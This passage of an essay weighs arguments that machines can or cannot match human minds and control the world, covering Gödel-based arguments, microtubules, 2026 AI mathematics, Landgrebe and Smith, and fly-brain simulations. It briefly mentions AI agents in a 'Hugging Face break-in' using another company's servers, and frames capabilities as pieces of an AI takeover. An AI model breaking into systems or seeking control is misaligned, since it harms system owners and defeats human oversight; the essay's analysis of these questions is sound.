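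In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas's paper of almost the same title, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley suspected "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He offered a sentence much like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everybody except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that is because the sentence is about him, not because they have a power of insight that he lacks.

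Paul Benacerraf, another American philosopher, worked out in 1967 that the argument establishes only that if I am a machine, I can't know both which machine I am and that it is consistent. Such a limit on self-knowledge is compatible with my being a machine.

### Penrose's version

Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by following any procedure they could know to be *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. They might still follow a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound, but Penrose found that incredible. He doubted that natural selection would have given our ancestors a hidden procedure for advanced mathematics, since they had no use for it. He also argued that if robots learned mathematics by training, their procedure would not be hidden, because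 their builders would know the rules of the training. But knowing the rules by which a system learns is much easier than knowing that everything it will assert is true.

His later argument tries to avoid having to inspect the system.

1. Suppose that I am F, in the sense that F proves exactly the mathematics I can establish beyond doubt.
2. I know that whatever I establish beyond doubt is true, so on this supposition F is sound.
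3. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the result F*. On the same supposition F* is sound too, so its Gödel sentence G* is true.
4. I have now established G* by supposing that I am F. Since F* contains everything I can establish on that supposition, F* must prove G*.
5. But by Gödel's theorem, F* cannot prove G*.

This is a contradiction, so Penrose concluded that I am not F, whatever F is.

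The argument depends on the second step. In 1995, Chalmers argued that this step causes a contradiction even if minds are not machines. An example is the sentence "I will never establish this sentence". If I established it, it would be false, and I know that I establish only truths. So I will never establish it, which means it is true, and I have just established it. Penrose can answer that he needs to be certain only about exact statements, such as that a particular computation never stops, and this sentence is not one. But the contradiction in his argument still comes from two assumptions together, that I am F and that I know my reasoning is sound. He rejects the first, but someone who thinks minds are machines can reject the second.

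Penrose answered the objection that mathematicians make mistakes by saying that they can correct them, and that his argument concerns what they could establish in principle by their own standards. Everything that survives such checking may be true, but his argument also requires mathematicians to *know* that all of it is true.

The logician Solomon Feferman found technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, but Penrose said they did not affect his main case. Feferman himself thought it very implausible that the mind is a computer, but he did not think Gödel's theorem supported Penrose. He later suggested that mathematicians might follow fixed general principles that they keep applying to new concepts. For example, they apply the same principle of induction to each new property of numbers they define. They would then be reasoning by rules, but not within any formal system with a fixed vocabulary,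 so asking whether the mind is a formal system may be too simple.

Gödel's conclusion was more cautious than Lucas's or Penrose's. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or some problems about equations in whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable, by people as well as machines. If my mathematical ability is that of some consistent system F, then I can't settle any problem that F can't settle. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he didn't claim that his theorems proved it.

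### Uncomputable physics in the brain

Penrose thinks that the brain is physical, so his conclusion requires a physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum physics doesn't provide one. A computer can calculate the theory's predictions to any desired accuracy, though often very slowly, and choosing at random among the predicted outcomes gives no insight into mathematics.

In quantum theory, a particle can be in a combination of states, but a measurement finds it in only one. Penrose proposed that gravity causes such combinations to collapse into single states, and that the result of the collapse is uncomputable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the brain uses this collapse in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside its cells.

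The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the warm surroundings would destroy quantum combinations in microtubules within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas a nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated a much longer time. Sandro Donadi and colleagues later looked for the faint radiation that a simple version of gravitational collapse should produce. Their detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded too little radiation for that version to be right, though Penrose's own version does not predict the radiation. In 2024, Sana Khan and colleagues found that rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic if they had first received a drug that binds to microtubules. This is some evidence that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but not that they do anything uncomputable.

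In *The Mind in the Machine*, a personal essay critical of Penrose, Hodges (1998) called the microtubule proposal highly speculative and unconfirmed. That is still true of the claim that matters here, that some process in the brain is uncomputable, because none of the experiments since then tested it.

### What an unprovable sentence would cost a controller

Suppose Lucas and Penrose are right that people can see the truth of sentences no computer can prove. A computer that runs a dam and reasons in a formal system would be unable to prove that system's Gödel sentence, which means that no number has a certain complicated arithmetical property. The water in the reservoir will behave the same way whether or not the computer has proved the sentence.

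If the computer did need G, it could adopt "F is consistent" as a new axiom, and the enlarged system would prove G. It could then add the consistency of the enlarged system, and so on. Each system would leave some sentence unprovable, but the next system would prove that sentence. The computer might be wrong that F is consistent, but so might a person who claims to see that it is.

The computer could also act on statements that it hasn't proved. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that sometimes adopts a conjecture as an axiom and drops it if it leads to a contradiction. One of his examples was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lucas objected that such a machine might adopt the *negation* of its Gödel sentence, which is false but need never lead to a contradiction. If the machine had careful rules for choosing its conjectures,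 those rules would define another formal system, with its own Gödel sentence.

These are good objections to treating the machine as a perfect model of a mathematician, but a controller doesn't have to be one. Banks protect payments with codes that depend on the difficulty of factorising very large numbers. Nobody has proved that this is difficult, but banks assume it is because experts have failed for decades to find a fast method. A machine could make the same assumption for the same reason.

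The halting problem is similar. No general method can determine whether any given planning program the dam's computer might run will eventually stop. But the engineers can set a timer that moves the gates to a position already known to be safe if a program hasn't produced an answer after ten seconds. They need a time limit anyway, because an answer is useful only if it arrives before the flood.

Gödel's results could cause trouble for a machine that required proof before relying on anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A machine might hand control to a successor only after proving that whatever the successor proves is true. It couldn't prove this about a successor that reasons in a system as strong as its own, so each generation would have to use a weaker system than the last. People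 avoid the problem by not requiring such proofs. A hospital hires a surgeon on the evidence of her training and past operations, and a machine could similarly choose a successor by testing it, though either can choose badly.

Lucas conceded that we could build a machine to simulate any desired *piece* of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. This concession is even more important for control, because running a bank, breaking into a power station and carrying out any particular plan to take control of the world are all pieces of behaviour. He also accepted that a sufficiently complicated machine might begin "to have a mind of its own" and answer its Gödel question correctly. He would then say that it was no longer a machine, but people could still lose control to it.

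Penrose could reply with his broader view that unprovable sentences reveal something uncomputable in human understanding generally. If he is right, computers might lack an ability that people use all the time. Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"* reports that he still argues from Gödel's theorem, and quotes him as saying that AI devices will not be conscious "unless they bring new ideas". If computers lack mathematical understanding and this limits what they can do, the limits should be visible in research mathematics, which depends on new ideas more than most work does.

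### AI mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a set of research-level problems called Tier 4. In July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the original 50. Epoch later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, including easier ones, and released a corrected Tier 4 of 43 problems in June 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set. Astra then solved the only problem still unsolved by any AI system. However, these problems have definite answers that a program can check and that mathematicians had already worked out.

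Open problems are a better test of new ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful public service of that kind. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

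Only about 42 per cent of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that one. It also revised 14 more, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean check will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

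Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians has confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and hasn't published the ones the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't judge how reliable it is. They also can't repeat the work until the model is available. Until then, Sutherland advises treating the claim that a single agent solved these problems from a single prompt as unverified.

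A Lean check establishes that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what the announcement claims. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, so there may be two different proofs.

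A later claim, about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, has drawn stronger objections. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's model proved a weak kind of existence that the official prize problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the Lean proof could be flawless and still not prove what OpenAI announced.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The next day, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

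None of this refutes Penrose's argument. Every proof that Lean accepts belongs to a formal system with fixed rules, and he never denied that machines can find proofs in such systems. If Lean's system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that Lean cannot prove. No list of solved problems could settle the question either, because for any finite list of theorems, some machine can prove them all.

The results do leave his argument with little practical force. If human mathematicians have an uncomputable insight and these models don't, then the models have solved, without that insight, problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. They learned from what mathematicians wrote, so they may be borrowing the products of human insight. In Alpöge's case, a mathematician also guided the work. Woit sees few new ideas in the Yang–Mills material. But a machine without insight could keep borrowing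 in the same way.

Mathematicians now also depend on the kind of trust that Lucas thought set minds apart. Nobody can read 17 million lines and see that they are correct. People accept the proof because they trust Lean's checker and believe its axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, they can't prove that consistency without assuming something beyond those axioms.

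## Whether a computer could reproduce what a brain does

Price gives two biological arguments that a computer could do whatever a brain does. This may seem obvious if nothing in the brain is uncomputable. The view's most determined opponents agree that the brain is a physical system, but think nobody will ever model it well enough to build a machine with human intelligence.

### Price's two arguments from biology

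Price argues that evolution produced human intelligence mostly through the soft tissue inside our skulls, which scientists can examine. Once they understand how that tissue produces intelligence, they will know how to produce it artificially, at least in principle. Price calls this argument "the blow to the head" and adds that human intelligence is largely an accident of tight biological constraints. For example, a brain must fit through a birth canal, and evolution could make it only by modifying the brains of earlier animals, whereas a machine in a warehouse has neither constraint.

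Price allows that biology may have reached a limit that no technology can exceed, or that understanding how the brain works may be beyond us for the foreseeable future. He asks whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on either possibility. His question gives a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that scientists will succeed.

Price's other argument, "the blow from below", is a challenge to people who think that machines will never match us. He asks them what level of intelligence machines could reach, perhaps that of our fish ancestors or of early mammals, and what biology did next that no machine could do. He has no idea what a plausible answer would be. The question is only about what a machine could *do*, so it doesn't depend on whether the machine would have experiences like an animal's.

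The challenge works best against someone who believes in a difference in principle, because such a difference has to begin somewhere. It works less well against someone who thinks the task gets steadily harder, because a task can be impossible to finish even if no particular step is the impossible one. For example, no brick tower will reach the Moon, even though builders can add another brick to almost any tower.

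### Emulation and evolution

Chalmers gives two arguments like Price's, but with explicit premises. One is about emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.

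Therefore there will be such AI before long, unless something like a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

Chalmers defines a machine as a system of parts that interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. Emulation requires less insight than Price's argument does, because engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. They would still have to know which details matter.

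Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight, and people have both, so in principle they should be able to produce AI much faster. One objection is that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. We can't infer from our own existence how much luck it took, because beings who can ask the question exist only where evolution produced intelligence. An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't depend on copying a brain. Engineers could let programs vary and keep the best ones, though they might never understand the result.

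Chalmers points out that making emulations more accurate would not take them beyond human ability, since a better copy of an ordinary person would still have an ordinary person's abilities. But a thousand copies running at ten times human speed would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year. People already control a great deal by organising ordinary minds, and an organisation of emulations would be large, fast and easy to enlarge.

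### The case for mathematical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) give the most detailed reply to these arguments in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of their 2022 book. Its core argument is unchanged from the first edition.

1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
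3. No mathematical model can capture a complex system well enough for a computer to emulate it.

Therefore no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith also conclude that machines will not take control of the world. On the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, they mention the fear that AI could become an immortal dictator and reply, "Relax. Machines will not rule the world."

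Their argument distinguishes logic systems from complex systems. Explicit equations can capture the behaviour of a *logic system*. A pendulum clock is an example, because an engineer can consider it separately from its surroundings and calculate where the pendulum will be in an hour. In a *complex system*, the parts keep affecting one another, energy flows in from outside, and the same part may behave differently in a different context. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) gives the weather, the economy and turbulence as examples. A computer chip is complicated, with billions of parts, but it is still a logic system.

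In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) say that complex systems are *non-ergodic*. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example is an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so we can learn as much from following one of them as from a snapshot of them all.

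For a non-ergodic process, they borrow a gamble from Ole Peters, who works on the mathematics of economics. In each round, a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, since

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05.

But one win and one loss multiply a gambler's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, a typical gambler has 52 pence after 100 rounds. The expected average is about £13,000 because a few extremely lucky people have almost all the money.

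Complex systems also depend on the distant past. In noughts and crosses, a player needs to know only the present position. But what a woman says to her brother at dinner may depend on a quarrel they had as children, so the previous sentence is not enough to predict the next one. Mathematicians call a process *Markov* if its future depends only on its present state, and *non-Markov* if it also depends on its earlier history.

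Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning cannot handle these properties. Training fits a model to past examples, and low error on those examples reliably predicts low error on future cases only if those cases come from the same statistical distribution. People and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of case, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

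They also distinguish two kinds of intelligence, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Primal intelligence*, which people share with other higher animals, is the ability to learn and adapt to new situations, as when a fox learns to avoid a trap. *Objectifying intelligence*, which sets humans apart, allows us to step back from our surroundings and see ourselves, other people and things as objects with their own properties and powers. A trapper uses it to work out where the fox will go tomorrow and what the fox will notice.

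Objectifying intelligence doesn't by itself answer Price's challenge. It evolved after the early mammals, but that doesn't show that no machine could have it. A program that predicts where a fox will go and plans around the prediction does at least part of what the trapper does. To show that no machine could do the rest, Landgrebe and Smith have to rely on their argument about complexity.

### An impossibility without a proof

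Non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model, since a program of a few lines can simulate Peters's gamble exactly. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, but if so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. Dependence on the past isn't enough either, because a computer can keep records. For example, a bank's computer can charge more to anyone who has ever missed a payment, even if they missed it 20 years ago.

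Their point about training has a similar weakness. When conditions change, a low error in training doesn't guarantee good performance, but it doesn't imply bad performance. People have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and this is what they mean by intelligence. If so, at least one physical system copes with a changing world without a complete model of it, and they still need to explain why no computer could.

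The computer scientist William Rapaport, who worked at the same university as Smith, examined the first edition in detail. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for fully modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, because they say the solution cannot be found "for a priori reasons of mathematics" and compare the problem to the halting problem. The halting problem has been proved unsolvable, but Rapaport finds no proof of their claim in the book.

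Rapaport finds a series of statements in Landgrebe and Smith's argument that "we have no idea" how to do something, or that no existing mathematics can do it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model. But they reply that the discovery needed here would have to be even more far-reaching than the calculus, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, had ruled it out. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton might have said the same about the calculus. An expert's pessimism is some evidence that a problem is hard, but it doesn't prove that it has no solution.

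Rapaport also notices that Landgrebe and Smith almost define complex systems as systems that nobody can model predictively. This makes their third premise true by definition but their second much harder to establish. To show that the brain is a complex system in this sense, they would first have to show that nobody can model it, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. A textbook they cite takes the opposite view and calls complex systems "algorithmic".

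Landgrebe and Smith state their claim more carefully in their 2026 paper, where they respond to a principle proposed by Deutsch, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. They call this a conjecture, and they claim that nobody can obtain the equations, measurements and starting conditions needed to simulate a complex system. They don't claim that the system's behaviour is uncomputable once these are known. To simulate a brain exactly, one would need the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and of everything in the brain's surroundings that affects it.

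This claim is much more plausible, but it is a prediction that a certain kind of knowledge will always be out of reach, not a difference in principle between minds and computers. The prediction might be right, and a permanent practical obstacle could stop engineers as effectively as a proof of impossibility. However, it would only stop them from making an exact copy of a particular brain, and Chalmers's argument requires only approximate patterns of behaviour.

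In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith also say that even an approximation will fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". That is a serious problem for predicting what one particular system will do. A small error in today's measurements can make a weather forecast for next month useless. But a good weather model still produces realistic storms, even if they arrive on the wrong days. An emulation of a person would need the same sort of realism. It wouldn't have to do exactly what she would have done, since a worse night's sleep could also have changed what she did.

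Landgrebe and Smith might reply that intelligence depends on the whole system working properly, since alcohol and other drugs impair intelligence by disturbing only part of the brain. But coffee also changes the brain's chemistry, and people who drink it can still do their jobs. Some details of how the brain works must therefore matter a great deal and others hardly at all, and only research on brains can determine which.

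### Complete models and adequate ones

Rapaport thinks that Landgrebe and Smith set a standard that no human being meets. They say that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural surroundings, and that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. People drive without such proof and have accidents. A machine that drove as well as a person would match a human ability even if it sometimes crashed.

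A complete model might even be a handicap. Rapaport takes an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who observes that a balloonist has no use for a description of every atom in the balloon. Most of that information would be a distraction. All models, including the ones in our heads, leave things out, and thinking would be impossible if they didn't.

So the important question is whether partial models are good enough for the tasks concerned. Landgrebe and Smith don't accept test scores as evidence of this. They report that OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether systems can fix real software faults. The best systems had scored near 80 per cent. OpenAI had found that models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the answers had leaked into their training data. It also found serious flaws in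 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it checked, but some of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which would have made the models look worse than they were.

Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad tests don't prove their thesis. Leaked answers can't explain how a model solved previously unsolved mathematical problems. Landgrebe and Smith could respond that mathematics is a logic system, and so are the small grid games that GPT-6 Astra learned to play. Conversation is a better test of their argument because they gave it as an example of something a computer could never master.

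### What they said about conversation

*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argues that nobody can model human dialogue mathematically, and therefore that no program can master it. It gives three reasons. Dialogue doesn't meet the conditions of any known type of mathematical model. Dialogue also varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough training data. And people leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a machine can't learn it from the words alone.

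Landgrebe and Smith supported this with evidence about the chatbots of the time. Microsoft's XiaoIce, for example, gave bland answers such as "I don't know", and its conversation became less coherent the longer it went on. They thought either flaw would make anyone realise immediately that they weren't talking to a person. OpenAI's GPT-2, a newer kind of system, had correctly answered only 4.1 per cent of the questions in one test. They wrote that such systems would not learn to speak as humans do, even with vastly more data.

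Six years later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) described an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was chosen 56 per cent of the time, about as often as the people it was compared with. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, was chosen 23 per cent of the time.

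This contradicts the prediction that people would notice straight away, but it doesn't show that machines have mastered dialogue. Five minutes is a short time, and passing for human is a different skill from being good at conversation. Landgrebe and Smith had already said that Turing's version of the test was not a useful criterion. They would instead require a machine to discuss an open-ended range of topics without special effort from the person talking to it. It would also have to understand interruptions and silences, such as whether someone who has stopped talking is angry or just looking at a phone.

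Still, current systems can discuss almost any subject in ordinary language, which Landgrebe and Smith thought in 2019 was mathematically impossible. They now call language models "partial models" of a complex system. That may be the right description, but in using it they concede the main point. Nobody has a complete mathematical model of dialogue, yet at least for this ability, an incomplete one was enough to do much of what they had said no model could do.

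Machines will still make some mistakes. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith worry about a machine that asks a routine question when somebody urgently needs help, or that can't understand a pun. Rapaport replies that people make such mistakes too, and that a machine that missed a pun "might still 'rule the world'". Asking a routine question in an emergency would be a more serious mistake for a machine in control, but it would keep a machine from gaining control only if it happened often and in important situations.

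### New uses for old things

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, who study biology and complex systems, published a related argument in 2022. They start from how organisms find new uses for things. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its possible uses depend on what else is available and what somebody wants to do, and we can't deduce one use from another. They conclude that no algorithm could list all the uses in advance. New uses also arise through evolution. Feathers probably kept animals warm long before any feathered animal flew.

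Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that algorithms cannot have general intelligence because a program can search only among possibilities its design already allows for, whereas an organism can notice a possibility that nobody had defined.

A complete list of a screwdriver's uses may be impossible, but people don't have one either. Someone who needs to wedge a door looks for something thin and stiff and tries it, without first thinking of everything a screwdriver could do. A robot could do the same if it could predict from an object's shape and stiffness how it would behave under a door. Finding one good use is much easier than listing them all, just as a machine can prove many theorems even though no machine can prove every truth of arithmetic.

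They could answer that the programmers may never have thought to represent the useful property. This is a problem for a program that describes a screwdriver only by its length and price. A robot that learns from cameras and touch sensors receives much more detail than any programmer has described, so it might discover properties that nobody pointed out. In the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents also found a use for another company's servers that nobody had listed beforehand. But hacking was close to their assigned work, and computers are a much more orderly environment than a workshop or a forest.

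### A worm and two flies

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Astral Codex Ten observed in 2023 that we still can't model the worm's behaviour, which suggests that brains are hard to emulate.

That is true of the worm's behaviour as a whole, though researchers have built simulations in which a model of its nervous system interacts with a body and surroundings. The map records which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how chemicals in the body change their activity. When scientists measured how signals travel through the worm's nervous system, the results differed from what they had expected from its anatomy.

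The most ambitious recent work is on the fruit fly. Researchers now have *connectomes*, or wiring diagrams, of the brain and nerve cord of one adult female and one adult male. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used the female's connectome to simulate 172,433 neurons. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage, and if it rises high enough, the neuron fires and sends signals of its own. The more synapses (points of contact) two neurons share, the stronger the signal between them. Minnick and colleagues took these rules from an earlier model of the brain and didn't train the network.

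The researchers first tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven passed. When the simulated fly tasted sugar, for example, the neuron that extends its proboscis fired, and a bitter taste suppressed this response. Some failures had a clear cause. In a living fly, the neuron that triggers an escape jump is linked to a leg neuron partly by an electrical connection, which the map doesn't record. The simulated signal stopped there until the researchers added the connection by hand. The response to smells was also unrealistic. Each odour activated 68 per cent of the cells in one group, but only 5 to 10 per cent of those cells respond in a real fly. The researchers had to weaken one class of connections to correct this.

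Minnick and colleagues then put the network in a simulated body and let it look for 32 sources of odour in nine arenas. It reached 95 per cent of them, while a network with the same number of connections but shuffled partners reached 18 per cent. This seemed to show that the fly's real wiring could guide the body to a smell without any training.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and reached a different conclusion. In the original design, a hand-written rule slowed the legs on the side where the smell was stronger, which turned the fly towards it. The network affected this rule mainly through a single number for how attractive the smell was. When Muñoz Arias switched the rule off, the fly did no better than one walking at random. When he kept the rule and fixed the number, the wiring made almost no difference. The table gives the average number of odour sources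 reached, out of 32.

| Simulated fly | Original study | Rebuilt version | Rebuilt, number fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Smell-learning centre disabled | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |

The rebuilt fly is good evidence that the rule produced the navigation. It isn't an exact replication, because it scored well below the original and Muñoz Arias had to guess some details of the design.

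He also ran the female and male connectomes in bodies he made himself. Both bodies extended the proboscis when they tasted sugar. Their legs resisted a push, though the female's did so less reliably. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests in which he replaced the simulated muscles with various motors and artificial muscles. Circuits for individual legs produced a rhythm, but only in a simplified model that tracked how often neurons fired, not individual spikes. Only the male's network produced a take-off signal when a dark disc loomed towards it.

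Neither fly could stand up or walk on six legs, and in free flight both tipped over within about a quarter of a second. To get them to walk and fly, Muñoz Arias had to add controllers that engineers had designed or trained. The fly's network could then steer by sending direction commands to these controllers.

Someone who agrees with Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably point out that this is far from emulating a person. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as a fly's brain, and even the simulated fly doesn't work properly. But the failures don't show that a working model is impossible. Adding the electrical connection repaired one of them. Muñoz Arias suggests several causes for the lack of coordination, including missing information about the strength of connections and an inaccurate model of the body. Better measurements could test these explanations.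 If the simulated fly still couldn't walk after scientists had supplied all the missing data, the case for a deeper obstacle would be much stronger.

### Flying without a fly's brain

Simulated flies can already fly when an artificial neural network controls them instead of a copy of a fly's brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a detailed simulated fly body that Vaxenburg and colleagues built and controlled with such a network. They trained the network by rewarding it and by having it imitate the movements of real flies. It learned to walk, fly and make rapid turns. Muñoz Arias used a trained controller of this kind to keep his own simulated flies in the air after their biological wiring failed to.

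Some researchers combine the two methods. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller that uses the fly's wiring as its basic structure and can control the whole body's movements. But training can make up for wiring from the wrong animal. Muñoz Arias mentions a study in which a worm's connectome steered a fly's body, with a trained program translating its signals.

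These results count against Landgrebe and Smith's first premise, that copying the organ is the only way to get the ability. Aeroplanes are the traditional counterexample, because people learned to fly without understanding feathers. The flies are a closer counterexample, because both methods faced much the same task in simulated bodies, and training succeeded where copying the wiring failed. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder, and that no ladder could be long enough. They may be right that the organ cannot be copied, but a machine might still get the ability another way, just as a rocket can reach the Moon.

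They could reply that flying is a narrow skill with a clear measure of success, which is where they expect machine learning to work. In 2019, they accepted that machines could outdo people at games and other tasks that a computer can score automatically. General intelligence might still require something that only a brain can provide. But they also allowed that a being without our DNA or neurons could evolve to hold convincing conversations, if it had real intentions and enough time. So even on their view, something other than a human brain could have this ability, and the disagreement is about whether a computer could.

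Machines also don't acquire abilities in the order animals evolved them, so they are hard to place on Price's ladder. They can discuss contract law, but nobody has reproduced everything a worm with 302 neurons does. To use the worm as evidence that machines can't take control, someone would have to find something it does that a controller needs and that engineers can't achieve any other way.

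## Limits on control that would bind any mind

Nobody can say whether it will rain in London a year from today, and a perfect emulation of a human brain couldn't either. Some limits on control come from the world, so they apply to people and machines alike. If people are already close to these limits, machines may never control the world much better than people do, even if they have every capacity of the human mind.

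### Why forecasts run out

A system is *chaotic* if it follows exact rules but small differences in its starting state soon become large ones. Suppose x is the number of flies in a laboratory tank, as a fraction of the most the tank can hold, and it changes each week by the rule

next x = 4x(1 − x).

If the population starts at 0.300, it is about 0.45 after eight weeks, compared with about 0.72 if it starts at 0.301. The difference has grown from 0.001 to 0.27 because errors under this rule double every week on average.

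After t weeks, a small initial error e grows to about e × 2ᵗ. A biologist who can measure the population to within 0.001 can therefore forecast it for about eight weeks before her error reaches a quarter of the whole range. With an instrument a thousand times more accurate, she could forecast only ten weeks further, or about 18 weeks in all, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would add another ten. Being cleverer wouldn't help, because she already knows the rule exactly.

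Weather forecasters have a similar problem. In recent decades, better satellites, models and computers have extended useful forecasts by only about a day per decade. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the weather is even less predictable than it would be if errors simply doubled at a steady rate, because errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms. If so, each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the one before, and even almost perfect measurements might not allow detailed forecasts more than a few weeks ahead.

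### Steering what nobody can forecast

Poor long-range forecasts would rule out control only if a controller had to decide everything in advance. A controller that keeps measuring can correct its actions as it goes, so it needs to forecast only as far as its next correction.

In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small nudges can steer a chaotic system. Such a system has many states and cycles that it would stay in if nothing disturbed it, but the slightest push makes it leave them. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to one of these on its own, then keep it there with small adjustments.

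The flies have such a state at 0.75, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. A population of 0.76 would go to 0.73, then 0.79, then 0.67, swinging further away each week. Suppose the biologist can change the number 4 in the rule by up to 3 per cent in any week, for instance by adjusting the food. When the population is 0.76, she raises the number to 4.11. The next week's population is then on target, since 4.11 × 0.76 × 0.24 is about 0.75. This adjustment is too weak to work from most starting points, so she waits until the population comes close enough to 0.75, which happens about once every 60 weeks.

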